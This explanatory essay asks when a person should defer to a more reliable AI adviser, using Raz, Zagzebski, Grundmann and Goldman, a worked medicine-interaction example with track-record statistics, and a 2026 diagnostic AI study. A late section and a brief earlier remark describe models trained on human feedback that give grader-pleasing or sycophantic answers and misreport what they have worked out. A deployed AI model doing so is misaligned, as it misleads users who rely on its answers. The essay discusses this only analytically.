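# Epistemic preemption: whether to set your own reasoning aside for a more reliable AI adviser

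## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Epistemic preemption occurs when a person replaces their own reasons on a question with the judgement of an adviser who is more reliable on it. ("Epistemic" means to do with knowledge and belief.) Philosophers who study testimony, or belief based on what others say, disagree about whether people should respond to good advice this way. AI systems now answer many questions better than the people who ask them, so this fairly specialised dispute now matters in everyday life.

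A man wants to know whether his mother can safely take two medicines together. He reads both leaflets, finds no warning about the combination, looks up how the body breaks down each drug, and concludes that she can. Then he asks an AI system with a far better record than his on such questions, and it answers, without explanation, that she can't. Should his own reasoning still affect what he believes? Perhaps the AI's answer should replace it entirely, so that he is exactly as sure that the medicines are unsafe together as someone who got the same answer without doing any research. Or perhaps his reasoning still counts a little, and he should be slightly less sure than that person.

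Suppose that the man and the AI both answer a thousand yes-or-no questions, with "yes" and "no" equally likely beforehand. The AI is right 95% of the time and the man 70%, so the AI makes about 50 mistakes and he makes about 300. The example is awkward because his answers are much less reliable than the AI's but still carry some information. If he were right only half the time, they would be no better than coin tosses and nobody would want to weigh them.

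The AI is an epistemic authority for him. An epistemic authority is a person or system that someone has good reason to think is more reliable than they are on a given question. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, adds that the gap in reliability has to be substantial. If one party is right 80% of the time and the other 78%, we would not normally call the better one an authority for the other. A gap between 95% and 70% is wide enough.

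### Credence, evidence and defeaters

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Before the man opens the leaflets, his credence that the medicines are safe together is 0.5. Once he has reached his own conclusion, it should be 0.7 if he knows his record. Someone who has heard only the AI's answer should have a credence of 0.05 that the medicines are safe together, and so 0.95 that they are not.

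Evidence is anything that should change a credence, such as a leaflet, a blood test or another person's opinion. Even the man's own conclusion counts as evidence. Once he knows how often his conclusions are right, he can treat "I worked it out and got yes" as information about the medicines, much as he would if a friend had got yes.

New information can count against a belief in two ways, and the usual example comes from the philosopher John Pollock. You visit a factory and see widgets on a conveyor belt. They look red, so you believe they are red. If a foreman you trust then tells you that this batch is white, you have a rebutting defeater, a reason to think that your belief is false. If he instead tells you that a red lamp is shining on the belt, you have an undercutting defeater, a reason to think that your evidence does not support your belief. The widgets may still be red, but under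 the lamp they would look red whatever their colour. Their looking red is therefore no longer evidence of their colour, and you are back to whatever you thought before you looked.

After a rebutting defeater, the old evidence still counts but has to be weighed against opposing evidence, whereas after an undercutting defeater it no longer counts.

If the AI had told the man that his leaflets were printed before anyone had studied the combination, he would have an undercutting defeater for his reading. But the AI only said "no", which gives him a reason to think that his belief is false. It also weakens the support from his reading to some extent, because a much better judge's disagreement makes it more likely that he misread something. Much of the dispute about preemption is over whether the "no" removes that support entirely, so that he should treat his own reasons as he would treat the look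 of the widgets under the lamp.

### Raz on authority over action

The idea that one reason can replace others, and not just outweigh them, came into this debate from political philosophy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz tried to explain how it could be reasonable to do something because somebody in authority requires it. He answered that authorities can provide a service. McMyler summarises this view in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014), writing that authorities mediate between people and the reasons that already apply to them by issuing directives that both reflect and replace those reasons.

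Raz gives the example of two people who cannot agree about a debt and ask an arbitrator to settle it. The arbitrator decides on the strength of their arguments, so the decision reflects their reasons, but it also replaces those reasons. A party who then weighs the decision against his own arguments has not really accepted arbitration.

The idea that authority replaces reasons is Raz's pre-emption thesis. It holds that an authority's requirement, rather than being added to the other relevant reasons, should "exclude and take the place of some of them". It does not replace them all. An arbitrator's ruling about a debt, for example, does not displace considerations that nobody asked the arbitrator to settle. Raz pairs this with the normal justification thesis, a test of when authority is legitimate. Roughly, a person has authority over someone who would comply better with the reasons that apply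 to them by accepting that person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

By 2009 Raz was applying the same idea to belief. He wrote that to benefit from an expert, I have to let the advice "pre-empt my own assessment of the evidence". McMyler questions how well the parallel holds, pointing out that people give orders to change what others have reason to do, whereas nobody holds a belief for that purpose. If I copy my neighbour's gardening because she is good at it, I am not obeying her. He allows that telling somebody something is closer to giving an order, and an AI's reply to a question looks more like telling than like a belief the user happens to notice.

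Jäger takes a further difference from McMyler's later work. A soldier can obey an order without trusting that it is the right one, but believing a claim on an adviser's authority requires trusting the adviser to have got it right. So epistemic authority cannot come from holding an office or from the need for coordination, as a traffic policeman's authority can. It needs a connection with the truth, which in the man's case is the AI's record.

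### Zagzebski's four theses

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) set the terms of the current debate. She adapted Raz's account to belief, with four theses that correspond to his. They concern what a conscientious person should do, meaning someone who uses their faculties as carefully as they can to reach the truth.

The first condition on Zagzebski's list is content-independence. According to Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority*, this means that my reason for adopting the authority's belief does not depend on what the belief is. If the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. If the man would have accepted a "yes" from the AI at once, and balks only because the answer was "no", he is using the AI to confirm what he already thinks rather than treating it as an authority.

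Under the preemption thesis, which is the contested one, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason for me to believe it that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing" it and is not simply added to them. This wording is broader than Raz's, in which the authority's reason replaces only "some" of the others. Jäger notes that for Zagzebski replacing one's reasons is not the same as ignoring them. The man can remember everything in the leaflets and explain it to his sister, but it no longer supports his belief about the medicines.

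Another condition, dependence, carries over the requirement that an arbitrator's decision reflect the parties' own reasons. Applied to belief, it means that the authority should reach its view the way I would if I were better at forming beliefs. Zagzebski describes an authority, in a phrase that Jäger quotes, as "someone who does what I would do if I were more conscientious". It is unclear how strictly to read this for machines, which may work in ways nothing like a careful person's reasoning. But Baril reports that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so presumably she does not require a close resemblance. It may be enough that the user, if better informed, would endorse the method as a way of getting the truth.

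The last thesis, justification, states when somebody has this kind of authority for me. Zagzebski (2014) restates two versions of it in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*. In the first, I must conscientiously judge that I am more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one if I believe what the authority believes than if I try to figure the matter out myself. In the second, I must conscientiously judge that believing what the authority believes is more likely than figuring it out myself to give me a belief that survives my own conscientious reflection. She adds the second version because nobody can step outside their own faculties to check whether those faculties deliver the truth, so our only test of a belief is ultimately whether it holds up as we go on thinking and learning. In the running example both records are known, so the version about truth is enough, and the man satisfies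 it as soon as he compares 95 with 70.

Zagzebski holds that when someone meets either version, I should take their belief preemptively. The main support for this is the track record argument, on which anyone who mixes their own judgement with a better judge's will do worse than someone who simply follows the better judge. Her critics mostly accept that some people are better judges than others and that we should listen to them. But they deny that you should set your own reasons aside just because the AI is more reliable than you.

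They hold instead that an authority's judgement is strong evidence, which a person should weigh together with everything else they know. On this total evidence view, the person's own reasons still count, even if they carry much less weight than the authority's judgement.

Jäger separates two things that the preemption view combines when we apply it to credences. One is complete deference, which means adopting the authority's credence as your own, whatever yours was before. The other is replacing your reasons. You can do the first without the second. The man might weigh all his evidence, find that his own reading adds no information beyond the AI's answer, and finish at 0.95 while still following the total evidence view. The two views give different credences only if his opinion carries some information of its own. On the total evidence view, his disagreement should then leave him below 0.95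 in the AI's answer and his agreement should take him above it, while a preemptionist will stay at 0.95 either way.

### From human experts to machines

Some philosophers think that an epistemic authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which would exclude many AI systems and perhaps all of them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) finds it so clear that some AI systems already serve as authorities that he takes this as a reason to reject accounts that require beliefs. This dispute makes little difference for the man with the leaflets. If the AI is right 95% of the time, he has to decide what to do with that fact, whether or not the AI believes anything.

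In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered a much more extreme adviser, a machine that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. He asked which goals people should give such a machine. Because people might be wrong about morality, and even about what they themselves want, he suggested leaving part of the work of finding out to the machine. He supports this suggestion with his "principle of epistemic deference". On most topics, a future superintelligence would probably have a better chance than we do of being right, so he concludes that people should "defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible".

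Taken alone, that last clause sounds more sweeping than Bostrom's considered view. He offers the principle as a heuristic, and in an endnote he makes an exception for topics on which we have good reason to suppose that our own beliefs are more accurate. His example is what I am thinking at this moment, which I may know better than a superintelligence that cannot scan my brain. He then adds that we could drop the exception if the superintelligence has access to our opinions, because we could leave it to the machine to judge when those opinions deserve trust. (He sets aside some special cases involving information about who and where one is.)

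That addition suggests an option the man with the leaflets may have overlooked. He can tell the AI what he read and why he drew his conclusion, then ask again. The AI's new answer will then draw on his reasons. Whether he should still give his reasons some separate weight after that is a different question from whether he should have done so before.

People can already be in his position, without superintelligence. On 22 October 2026 the journal *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work like a panel of doctors. In simulated cases, they question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical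 emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), there were 304 hard cases, and physicians who worked without references scored 22%.

The same article reports a criticism from the news site TechCrunch that in a real hospital, specialists or teams would handle cases this hard, and the study did not test them. The result is still impressive, but it supports treating the system as an authority only for some doctors. A generalist working alone with a textbook faces an even wider gap than the one in the running example. The study compared the system with generalists, so it doesn't show a team of specialists how the system compares with them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. That limitation matters more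 for deciding how to treat patients than for deciding which diagnosis to believe.

Diagnosis also differs from the running example, which is a yes-or-no question, so when two parties disagree, one must be right. A physician and MAI-DxO can name different diseases and both be wrong, and on the hard cases the system was wrong about one time in six.

### Whom to believe, what to believe, what to do

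People who argue about deference to AI often treat these three questions as one, and much of their disagreement disappears when we separate them.

Whom to believe is a question about reliability. Here it depends on whether this AI is better than the man at judging whether medicines clash, which is not quite the same as being better at most things, or at medicine on average. He might look at past results, or at what pharmacists think of the system. Zagzebski's justification thesis is one answer to the question of whom to believe.

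Once the man has settled that the AI is the better judge, the question is what his credence should be and what it should rest on. Jäger and Lange both call this the deference question and keep it apart from the question of how to recognise an authority. The preemption view and the total evidence view are rival answers to it. The fact that AI systems make mistakes is no objection to preemption, because the man's credence of 0.95 already allows for them. If he were certain of the AI's answer, he would be trusting it more than its record supports.

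What to do depends on what is at stake as well as on credences. In the reverse case, the leaflets worry him and the AI's answer is that the combination is safe. If he sets his own reading aside entirely, his credence that it is safe is 0.95, which leaves a one in twenty chance that it isn't. Because the patient is his mother and a call to the pharmacist takes ten minutes, he should call. A preemptionist can agree, because calling doesn't require him to weigh the leaflets against the AI's answer. Somebody who weighs everything and ends up with a credence of 0.9 in the AI's answer will usually act as they would at 0.95, so we often can't tell from people's actions which of the two views they hold.

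Bostrom's principle involves all three. It starts from a claim about who is more likely to be right, concludes whose opinion to adopt, and then helps decide what goals to build into a machine. Someone could accept it as a rule for belief and still want further safeguards before acting on it, because so much would be at stake.

In the running example, the man can answer the first question because he is given the 95% and 70% figures. Outside the example, he would have to find figures for questions like his. Even a physician who has read the Microsoft study closely would need to decide whether her patient is more like the journal's hard cases, where the system's lead over generalists was 47 percentage points, or the emergency cases, where it was 33.

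## Establishing whether the AI is more reliable on the question at hand

The man needs some idea of how reliable the AI is before he can use either view of deference to decide what to believe. On the preemption view, he may replace his reasons only if he judges that the AI is more likely than he is to be right. On the total evidence view, he must give the AI's answer a weight that depends on how often such answers are right.

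A user can't settle whether an AI is more reliable than they are by asking it. If it replies that it gets such questions right 95% of the time, the user learns little, because a poor system could give that answer as easily as a good one. The AI might still point the user to something they can check without trusting it, such as a test that somebody else ran. Its stated confidence also becomes informative if someone has compared it with the AI's results and found that the two match, but then the user is relying on that comparison and not just on the AI's word.

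Even a preemptionist has to use their own reasoning at this stage. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. The man faces this tension as soon as he thinks, "It disagrees with the leaflets, so it can't be much good." If he may reason like that, he stops using the leaflets as evidence about the medicines only to use them as evidence about the AI. A preemptionist therefore needs him to judge the AI mainly on grounds other than his own opinion on this question.

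### Goldman's five sources of evidence

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) gives the standard list of evidence a novice can use to choose reasonably between two experts who contradict each other. For Goldman, a novice either has no opinions in the field or isn't confident enough in them to judge experts by them. The five sources of evidence are the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

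The man is choosing between an AI and himself, which is a slightly different problem. But Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that consensus, bias and track record matter for human experts because they bear on whether a source is likely to be correct, and that the same is true for AI systems. That seems right, although some of the five considerations are much less useful when the expert is a machine.

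A novice can sometimes see for himself that an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion, which Goldman calls direct justification. More often he can't assess the premises and can only infer expertise from how the speakers argue, for example when one rebuts every point and her opponent rebuts none. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise, since a well-coached witness gives them too. They are an even poorer sign in an AI, which can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

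An AI's explanation may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. Pesapane and Sardanelli (2025) point out in *Keeping AI in medicine and radiology within the framework of scientific method* that an explanation in terms clinicians recognise may be only post hoc. This undermines any inference from a good explanation to a reliable AI, but the explanation can still justify the answer directly. If the AI tells the man that one medicine blocks the enzyme that clears the other, and he confirms this in a reference book, he has a reason to think that the medicines clash, however the AI reached its answer.

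Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but hearing from a hundred of them should add nothing to hearing from him. Goldman explains that a second expert's agreement carries no information if he is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. This holds even if the second expert follows the first only 80% or 40% of the time.

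Suppose the man asks another AI that is also right 95% of the time, and it too answers that the medicines are unsafe together. If the two systems' errors are independent, so that whether one is right has no bearing on whether the other is, they will both be right on about 90% of questions and both wrong on only 0.25%. His credence in that answer should then rise from 0.95 to about 0.997. If the second AI merely reproduces the first one's answers, his credence should stay at 0.95. If the second AI makes the same mistake on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, his credence should rise only to about 0.974. Developers often train different systems on much the same text, so he shouldn't assume independence.

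On Goldman's account, credentials also rest on agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners think fundamental. For an AI, the nearest equivalents are scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and approvals from regulators. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, mention that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has approved an AI system for detecting skin cancer that can work autonomously. That is a serious credential, but for a narrow task. We can usually infer from a pharmacist's degree that she can do more than her exams tested, because we know roughly what else people who pass them can do, but we know much less about what else an AI can do when it passes a test.

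Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of published reports about new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Although an AI has no salary to protect, and Lange counts its freedom from economic pressure among its attractions, the company selling it has a financial interest and often runs the tests. Microsoft, for example, published the study of its own MAI-DxO. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want independent results as well. A company's interests can also affect the AI's answers, because training a model to please users may produce one that gives in when they push back.

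Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, because a question can be hard at one time and easy at another. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. If someone's predictions keep coming true, novices can infer that the person knows something they don't.

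The man can test an AI more thoroughly than a human expert, because it will answer three hundred questions of his choosing and no human expert would. He should favour questions whose answers came out after the developer trained the AI, since it may have seen older answers in training. But some answers always remain hard to check. If his mother takes both medicines and feels fine, that is only weak evidence that they are safe together, because the harm might be rare or slow.

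### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

All five of Goldman's sources bear on how likely an adviser is to be right. On belief-based accounts of authority, though, a good record isn't enough to make an adviser an authority. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out the argument that an authority must know or understand much more about its field than novices do, that this requires beliefs, and that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) have none.

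In 2025 Rico Hauswald considered three ways to respond: accept the conclusion, grant that the models have beliefs, or change the account of authority. He chose the last. On his functional view, as Mizrahi quotes it, to defer to a model is to treat its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough for you to adopt the attitude they suggest. The outputs must be reliably related to the truth, but the model doesn't need to have beliefs.

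Bell objects that this makes a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age, which he thinks is plainly unacceptable because it reduces authority to mere reliability. He may be right about how we use the word. But someone who wants to know a tree's age should trust a count of its rings over his own guess, whether or not he calls the rings an authority. Similarly, the man asking about the medicines wants to know whether to believe the answer.

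One of Mizrahi's two further objections is that language models are "bullshit machines", a term based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of "bullshit" for talk that is indifferent to the truth. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" The question is fair, since a thermometer is also indifferent to the truth but can still be reliable. If indifference makes a model's answers worse, that will show up in its record. Otherwise, it is hard to see why the man should mind.

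The other objection is that a model can't take responsibility for its answers. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) holds that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them. This seems too strong if the man has tested a system thoroughly and found that it is nearly always right. But responsibility still gives him some evidence that a system is reliable, because a company that has to answer for its product's mistakes has a reason to look for them.

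Part of the dispute is over whether to compare AI with human experts at all. Boisseau argued against the comparison in 2026, and had already complained in the abstract of a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, that people "unscrupulously" present such systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the comparison was only meant to show that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that an AI might be both a scientific instrument and an expert, categories we usually keep apart. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, had similarly found features of both in AI and argued that scientists' grounds for relying on it are philosophically new.

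If Majszak and Sartori are right about the purpose of the comparison, people may still have reason to defer to AI systems that aren't experts. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise. The man could accept that and still have good reason to believe the answer.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou's argument is specific to medicine. Following the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, they locate a doctor's authority in the scientific method behind her practice, not in the doctor herself. They say medicine is concerned with why things happen as well as what happens, whereas machine learning finds correlations. They conclude that AI should remain a tool of medicine, and not become an authority, until medicine has a way to accommodate that difference.

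Alex London's counterexample is lithium, which doctors prescribe to stabilise mood although nobody knows why it works, so in practice medicine already accepts results without explanations. Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medicine tries to close such gaps, for instance by running randomised trials, and that accepting something merely because it works is a pragmatic choice, not an epistemic one.

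That answer is not very convincing. A randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing how, and they say themselves that evidence-based medicine ranks such trials at the top of its hierarchy of evidence and reasoning about mechanisms near the bottom. If an AI's answers about drug combinations are right 95% of the time, that is an ordinary epistemic reason to believe the next one. The argument also applies less well to a chatbot that has learned from the medical literature, which can pass on causal findings that people made by other means.

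The worry about correlations is justified, however. Suppose an AI learned from the records of hospitals where doctors gave these two medicines together only to fairly robust patients. The combination will look harmless in the records, and the AI may score well on other patients from the same hospitals, but neither result would show that the combination is safe for the man's mother if she is frail.

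### Reliability on which questions?

A figure such as "the AI is right 95% of the time" is an average over some set of questions, but any single question belongs to many sets. Suppose a man asks about a pair of medicines for an elderly woman, and the leaflets don't cover that pair. His question is one of many about medicines, but it also belongs to the sets of questions about pairs of medicines, about pairs taken by elderly women, and about pairs the leaflets don't cover. The AI could have a different success rate on each set. Deciding which rate to use is known as the reference class problem. It has no general solution, because a narrower class resembles his case more closely but usually contains fewer examples from which to estimate the rate.

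An AI's average accuracy can differ greatly from its accuracy on a particular kind of question. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions about pairs of medicines, 900 about common pairs and 100 about rare ones. An AI that gets 882 of the common ones and 68 of the rare ones right scores 95% overall. But if the man is asking about a rare pair, the relevant figure is 68%, slightly lower than his own 70%.

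But his 70% is also an average, and he probably does worse on rare pairs too, perhaps no better than a coin toss. He needs to compare his accuracy with the AI's on the same kind of question before concluding that he is the better judge.

He also cannot assume that the AI will struggle wherever people do. In the Microsoft study, generalists with reference materials scored 11 percentage points lower on the very hard journal cases than on the more typical emergency ones, while MAI-DxO scored 3 points higher. The two sets may differ in ways other than difficulty, but how hard a question feels to a person is evidently an unreliable guide to how hard it is for an AI. It is safer to look for tests of the AI on similar questions. One of Lange's grounds for withholding deference is that the question lies outside the AI's validated domain.

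The man can always put his question in one narrower class, the questions on which he and the AI disagree. Someone who holds the total evidence view will use the AI's success rate on those questions, while a preemptionist will keep using its rate on all questions of the kind he is asking.

### What a private track record can establish

If no published test fits, he could build his own record of the AI's accuracy. Suppose he asks the AI 50 questions about medicines over a few months, checks every answer with a pharmacist, and finds all 50 correct.

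An AI with a 6% error rate has about a 4.5% chance (0.94^50) of getting 50 questions right in a row. So the man can rule out error rates above about 6% with 95% confidence, meaning that at any higher rate a perfect run would happen less than one time in twenty. He can't rule out 5%, the error rate of the AI in the running example, because an AI with that rate would still get all 50 questions right about one time in thirteen.

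If the AI answers every test question correctly, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate. For 50 questions the bound is 6%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300 correct answers in a row. One mistake among the 50 would raise the bound to about 9%.

This bound is more cautious than the credence he should have in the next answer. If he started by thinking every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after 50 correct answers out of 50, his credence that the next will be correct should be 51/52, or about 0.98. The bound is more useful when a mistake would do serious harm and he wants to know how high the AI's error rate could plausibly be.

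A user can find out whether an AI is more reliable than he is with relatively few questions. Suppose he is right 70% of the time. An AI with the same accuracy would get nine in a row right about 4% of the time, so nine straight correct answers are decent evidence that the AI is more reliable than he is, provided he chose the number nine beforehand and didn't start counting after its last mistake. That may be enough for him to regard it as an authority. To know how sure he should be of its answers, he has to estimate its reliability, which takes many more questions.

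All these calculations assume that the questions he tested the AI on are a fair sample of the kind he wants to ask next. A pharmacist could answer all 50, so he could have asked the pharmacist instead. The AI's record is weaker evidence about questions that neither he nor the pharmacist could answer, where a reliable AI would be most useful to him.

### Knowing the answer and reporting it

To give the man a correct answer, an AI normally has to work it out and then report it faithfully. His record of its answers tests both at once. A system that finds the right answer 98% of the time and reports what it found 97% of the time will be right on about 95% of yes-or-no questions. So will a system that always reports faithfully but finds the right answer only 95% of the time. He can therefore rely on either system equally for the next question of the same kind.

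It can matter a great deal whether an AI fails to work out the right answer or works it out but fails to report it. The first kind of failure should be most common on hard questions. The second may be most common where nobody will check the answer, or where the AI's training has favoured a different one. Its human counterpart is the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's "predatory expert", who is fully qualified but abuses people's trust. Making an AI more capable should help it find the right answer, but won't by itself make it more likely to report that answer.

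Training can make a language model's answers differ from what it has worked out. Developers commonly train these models partly on human feedback, which Bell lists among the features of AI systems that have no counterpart in human experts. People grade a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those graded highly. The model may therefore learn to give answers that earn high grades, whether or not they match what it has worked out.

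Someone can take this possibility seriously and still believe an AI about whether two common, well-studied medicines interact badly. The people or programs that grade a model can tell which answers to that sort of question are right, so the model gets high scores by giving right answers. When graders can't tell, it gets high scores by giving answers that look right to them. A model that had learned only to score well could therefore match an honest one on all 50 of the man's questions, because the pharmacist could mark every one of them. But graders may never have been able to mark answers to questions like whether his mother, with her particular mix of illnesses, would live longer without either medicine. If he asks that, he has much less reason to expect the AI to be right 95% of the time.

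## Setting your own reasons aside: the case for preemption

Suppose the man has found tests of the AI on questions much like his, and they give him good reason to think it is right 95% of the time. His own reading had led him to conclude that the medicines are safe together. Preemptionists think he should now stop using that reading as evidence about the medicines. Their best-known argument is based on counting mistakes.

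### The track record argument

In Raz's example, I have to decide whether to sell some shares, and a financial expert advises me. All I know about her is that she makes the right decision more often than I do. Keren sets out the rest of the argument in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. If I always take the expert's advice, I will make mistakes exactly as often as she does. If I instead weigh her advice against my own judgement, giving hers more weight but letting mine win some of the time, I will side with the worse judge whenever mine wins. I may do better than I would alone, but I will do worse than she does. Raz concludes that "only by allowing the authority's judgment to pre-empt mine altogether" can I match her. Zagzebski thinks the argument works equally well when the question is what to believe.

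We can check this using the thousand questions in the running example. If the man and the AI make independent errors, he is right on 70% of the questions the AI gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong.

| | Man right | Man wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 665 | 285 | 950 |
| AI wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Because the questions are yes-or-no, the man and the AI give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong. They therefore agree on 680 questions and disagree on 320. The AI is right on 285 of the disagreements and the man on 35.

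If he follows the AI throughout, he gets 950 questions right. If he instead tosses a coin whenever they disagree, he will side with himself about 160 times and be right in 17 or 18 of those cases. He will side with the AI in the other 160 or so and be right in 142 or 143. With the 665 questions they both got right, his total is 825. Siding with himself in only a tenth of the disagreements would give him 925, and siding with himself in all of them would give him 700, his score without the AI.

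The man is also much less reliable when he disagrees with the AI than he is overall. He is wrong on 30% of all the questions, but on 89% of those where they disagree.

The coin matters because it means he has no idea which 35 disagreements he gets right. If he could pick those out, he would score 985. Even an imperfect way of picking them would help if he was right in more than half the cases where he sided with himself. But he starts out right in only 11% of disagreements, so he would need a very good sign that the AI had made a mistake.

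Jennifer Lackey suggests that a layperson's certainty that the authority is wrong could be such a sign. Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, doubts this, citing the psychologist David Dunning's work on how people judge their own competence. People tend to feel sure of an answer when they can give reasons for it, when it comes to them easily and when it fits what they already believe. Someone who knows little about medicines could meet all three conditions and still be wrong. But Grundmann admits that only evidence about real people can settle whether they would do better by making exceptions when they feel certain.

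Lackey also points out that a person could keep weighing their own reasons and still match the authority's record, if the authority's judgement always outweighed them. Grundmann replies that we can't choose weights just to get that result, because they have to reflect how trustworthy each judge is. He imagines an authority whose credence in some claim is 0.55 and a layperson whose credence is 0.1. If the layperson thinks the authority is twice as trustworthy as she is and averages the two credences accordingly, her new credence is 0.4. She still thinks the claim is more likely false than true, although the authority thinks the opposite.

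That example depends on an authority with almost no opinion and a layperson who is nearly certain, and it assumes that weighing means averaging. If the AI's credence that the medicines are unsafe together is 0.95 and the man's is 0.3, averaging them in the same way gives him about 0.73. He still gives the AI's answer, as he would in every other disagreement. He scores 950 whether he replaces his reasons or weighs them like this, so the track record argument gives him no grounds for preferring either.

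The argument also assumes that he has to answer yes or no. When the question is what to believe, he can also suspend judgement, and Keren thinks he sometimes should if he and the authority disagree. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that his own record will be best if he does so when the authority does. She allows that someone who minds believing falsehoods more than missing truths might reasonably suspend judgement more often.

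### Counting the same evidence twice

Another argument for preemption is that people who add their own reasons to an expert's judgement count some evidence twice. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* also traces this argument to Raz.

Suppose that only two studies bear on whether the medicines are safe together. The man has read the smaller one, whose results are three times as likely if the medicines are safe as if they are unsafe. The AI has read both, and the larger study's results are 57 times as likely if the medicines are unsafe as if they are safe. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the studies together make it 19 times as likely (57 divided by 3) that the medicines are unsafe as that they are safe. The AI therefore reports a credence of 0.95 that they are unsafe.

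If the man adjusts the AI's answer for the small study, he divides the odds by 3 a second time. The odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1, and his credence that the medicines are unsafe falls to 0.86. But the AI had already accounted for the small study when it arrived at 0.95, which is the credence the two studies together support. He can reach that credence only by leaving the study he has read out of his own calculation.

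The same mistake can make people too confident. If both studies had suggested that the medicines were unsafe, and the man had counted the small one in addition to the AI's answer, he would have been more confident than the evidence justified. So the argument applies to reasons for the AI's answer as well as reasons against it.

This is a good argument about the studies. But the man also knows that somebody who is right 70% of the time has concluded that the medicines are safe, and using that fact is less obviously double counting. Grundmann discusses a similar point in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*. Two friends who have been right equally often in the past split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Grundmann argues that the first friend can't count her belief in $43 as evidence on top of the calculation that produced it. But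 he accepts that she has additional evidence in the fact that someone as good at mental arithmetic as her friend got $43, and that using it is not double counting.

He makes this concession about equals. A less reliable person's conclusion should count for less, but it is hard to see why counting it would become double counting. In the two-study case, the man's conclusion adds nothing because he drew it from a study that the AI has already weighed correctly. But in the running example, his errors are independent of the AI's, so the AI's answers can't already contain all the information in his.

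### Grundmann's argument that departing from the expert is irrational

Thomas Grundmann, a philosopher at the University of Cologne, thinks a better argument for preemption starts from what it is rational to believe. In *Preemptive Authority* (2021), he imagines a pupil, Sara, whose teacher tells her Einstein discovered that two events are not always either simultaneous or not simultaneous. All her experience suggests otherwise, but she knows that Einstein is far better than she is at reasoning about physics and has almost certainly considered the everyday experiences that make his claim seem strange.

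If Sara adds those experiences to Einstein's judgement, she will be at least slightly less sure of his claim than he is. She will have moved away from a judgement she regards as better than her own because of evidence that Einstein has already considered. Grundmann thinks she must have made a mistake. She may have counted evidence twice, used evidence that Einstein could have told her was false or irrelevant, or weighed the evidence badly.

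He turns this into a short argument:

- When a layperson considers domain-specific evidence that the expert has already considered, in addition to the expert's judgement, her own judgement will differ from the expert's.
- When her judgement differs from the expert's under these conditions, it is most likely irrational.
- So when she considers such evidence in addition to the expert's judgement, her own judgement will most likely be irrational.

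Domain-specific reasons are the kind of reasons that the authority itself uses to judge the question. For the man, they include the leaflets and what he read about how the body breaks down the two drugs. If he learned that a regulator had withdrawn its approval of the AI, that would be a different kind of reason, which he could still use under Grundmann's argument.

The argument is valid. The premise that Sara's judgement will differ is plausible if a judgement is a credence, because any evidence she gives some weight should move her credence at least a little. The premise that the difference is most likely irrational is harder to defend. Grundmann defends it only for cases where three conditions hold, all about what the layperson has reason to believe.

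The layperson must have no reason to believe that she has domain-specific evidence the expert lacks. Suppose the man's mother once came out in a rash after taking both medicines, and he forgot to tell the AI. The AI's answer doesn't preempt that evidence. In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, Grundmann adds that an expert needn't know all of a layperson's evidence, as long as she has considered the noteworthy kinds. An AI trained on the medical literature has probably considered what leaflets usually say, but it can't consider a rash that nobody has mentioned. Lange warns that users may wrongly assume that an AI with a good record has already considered their reasons.

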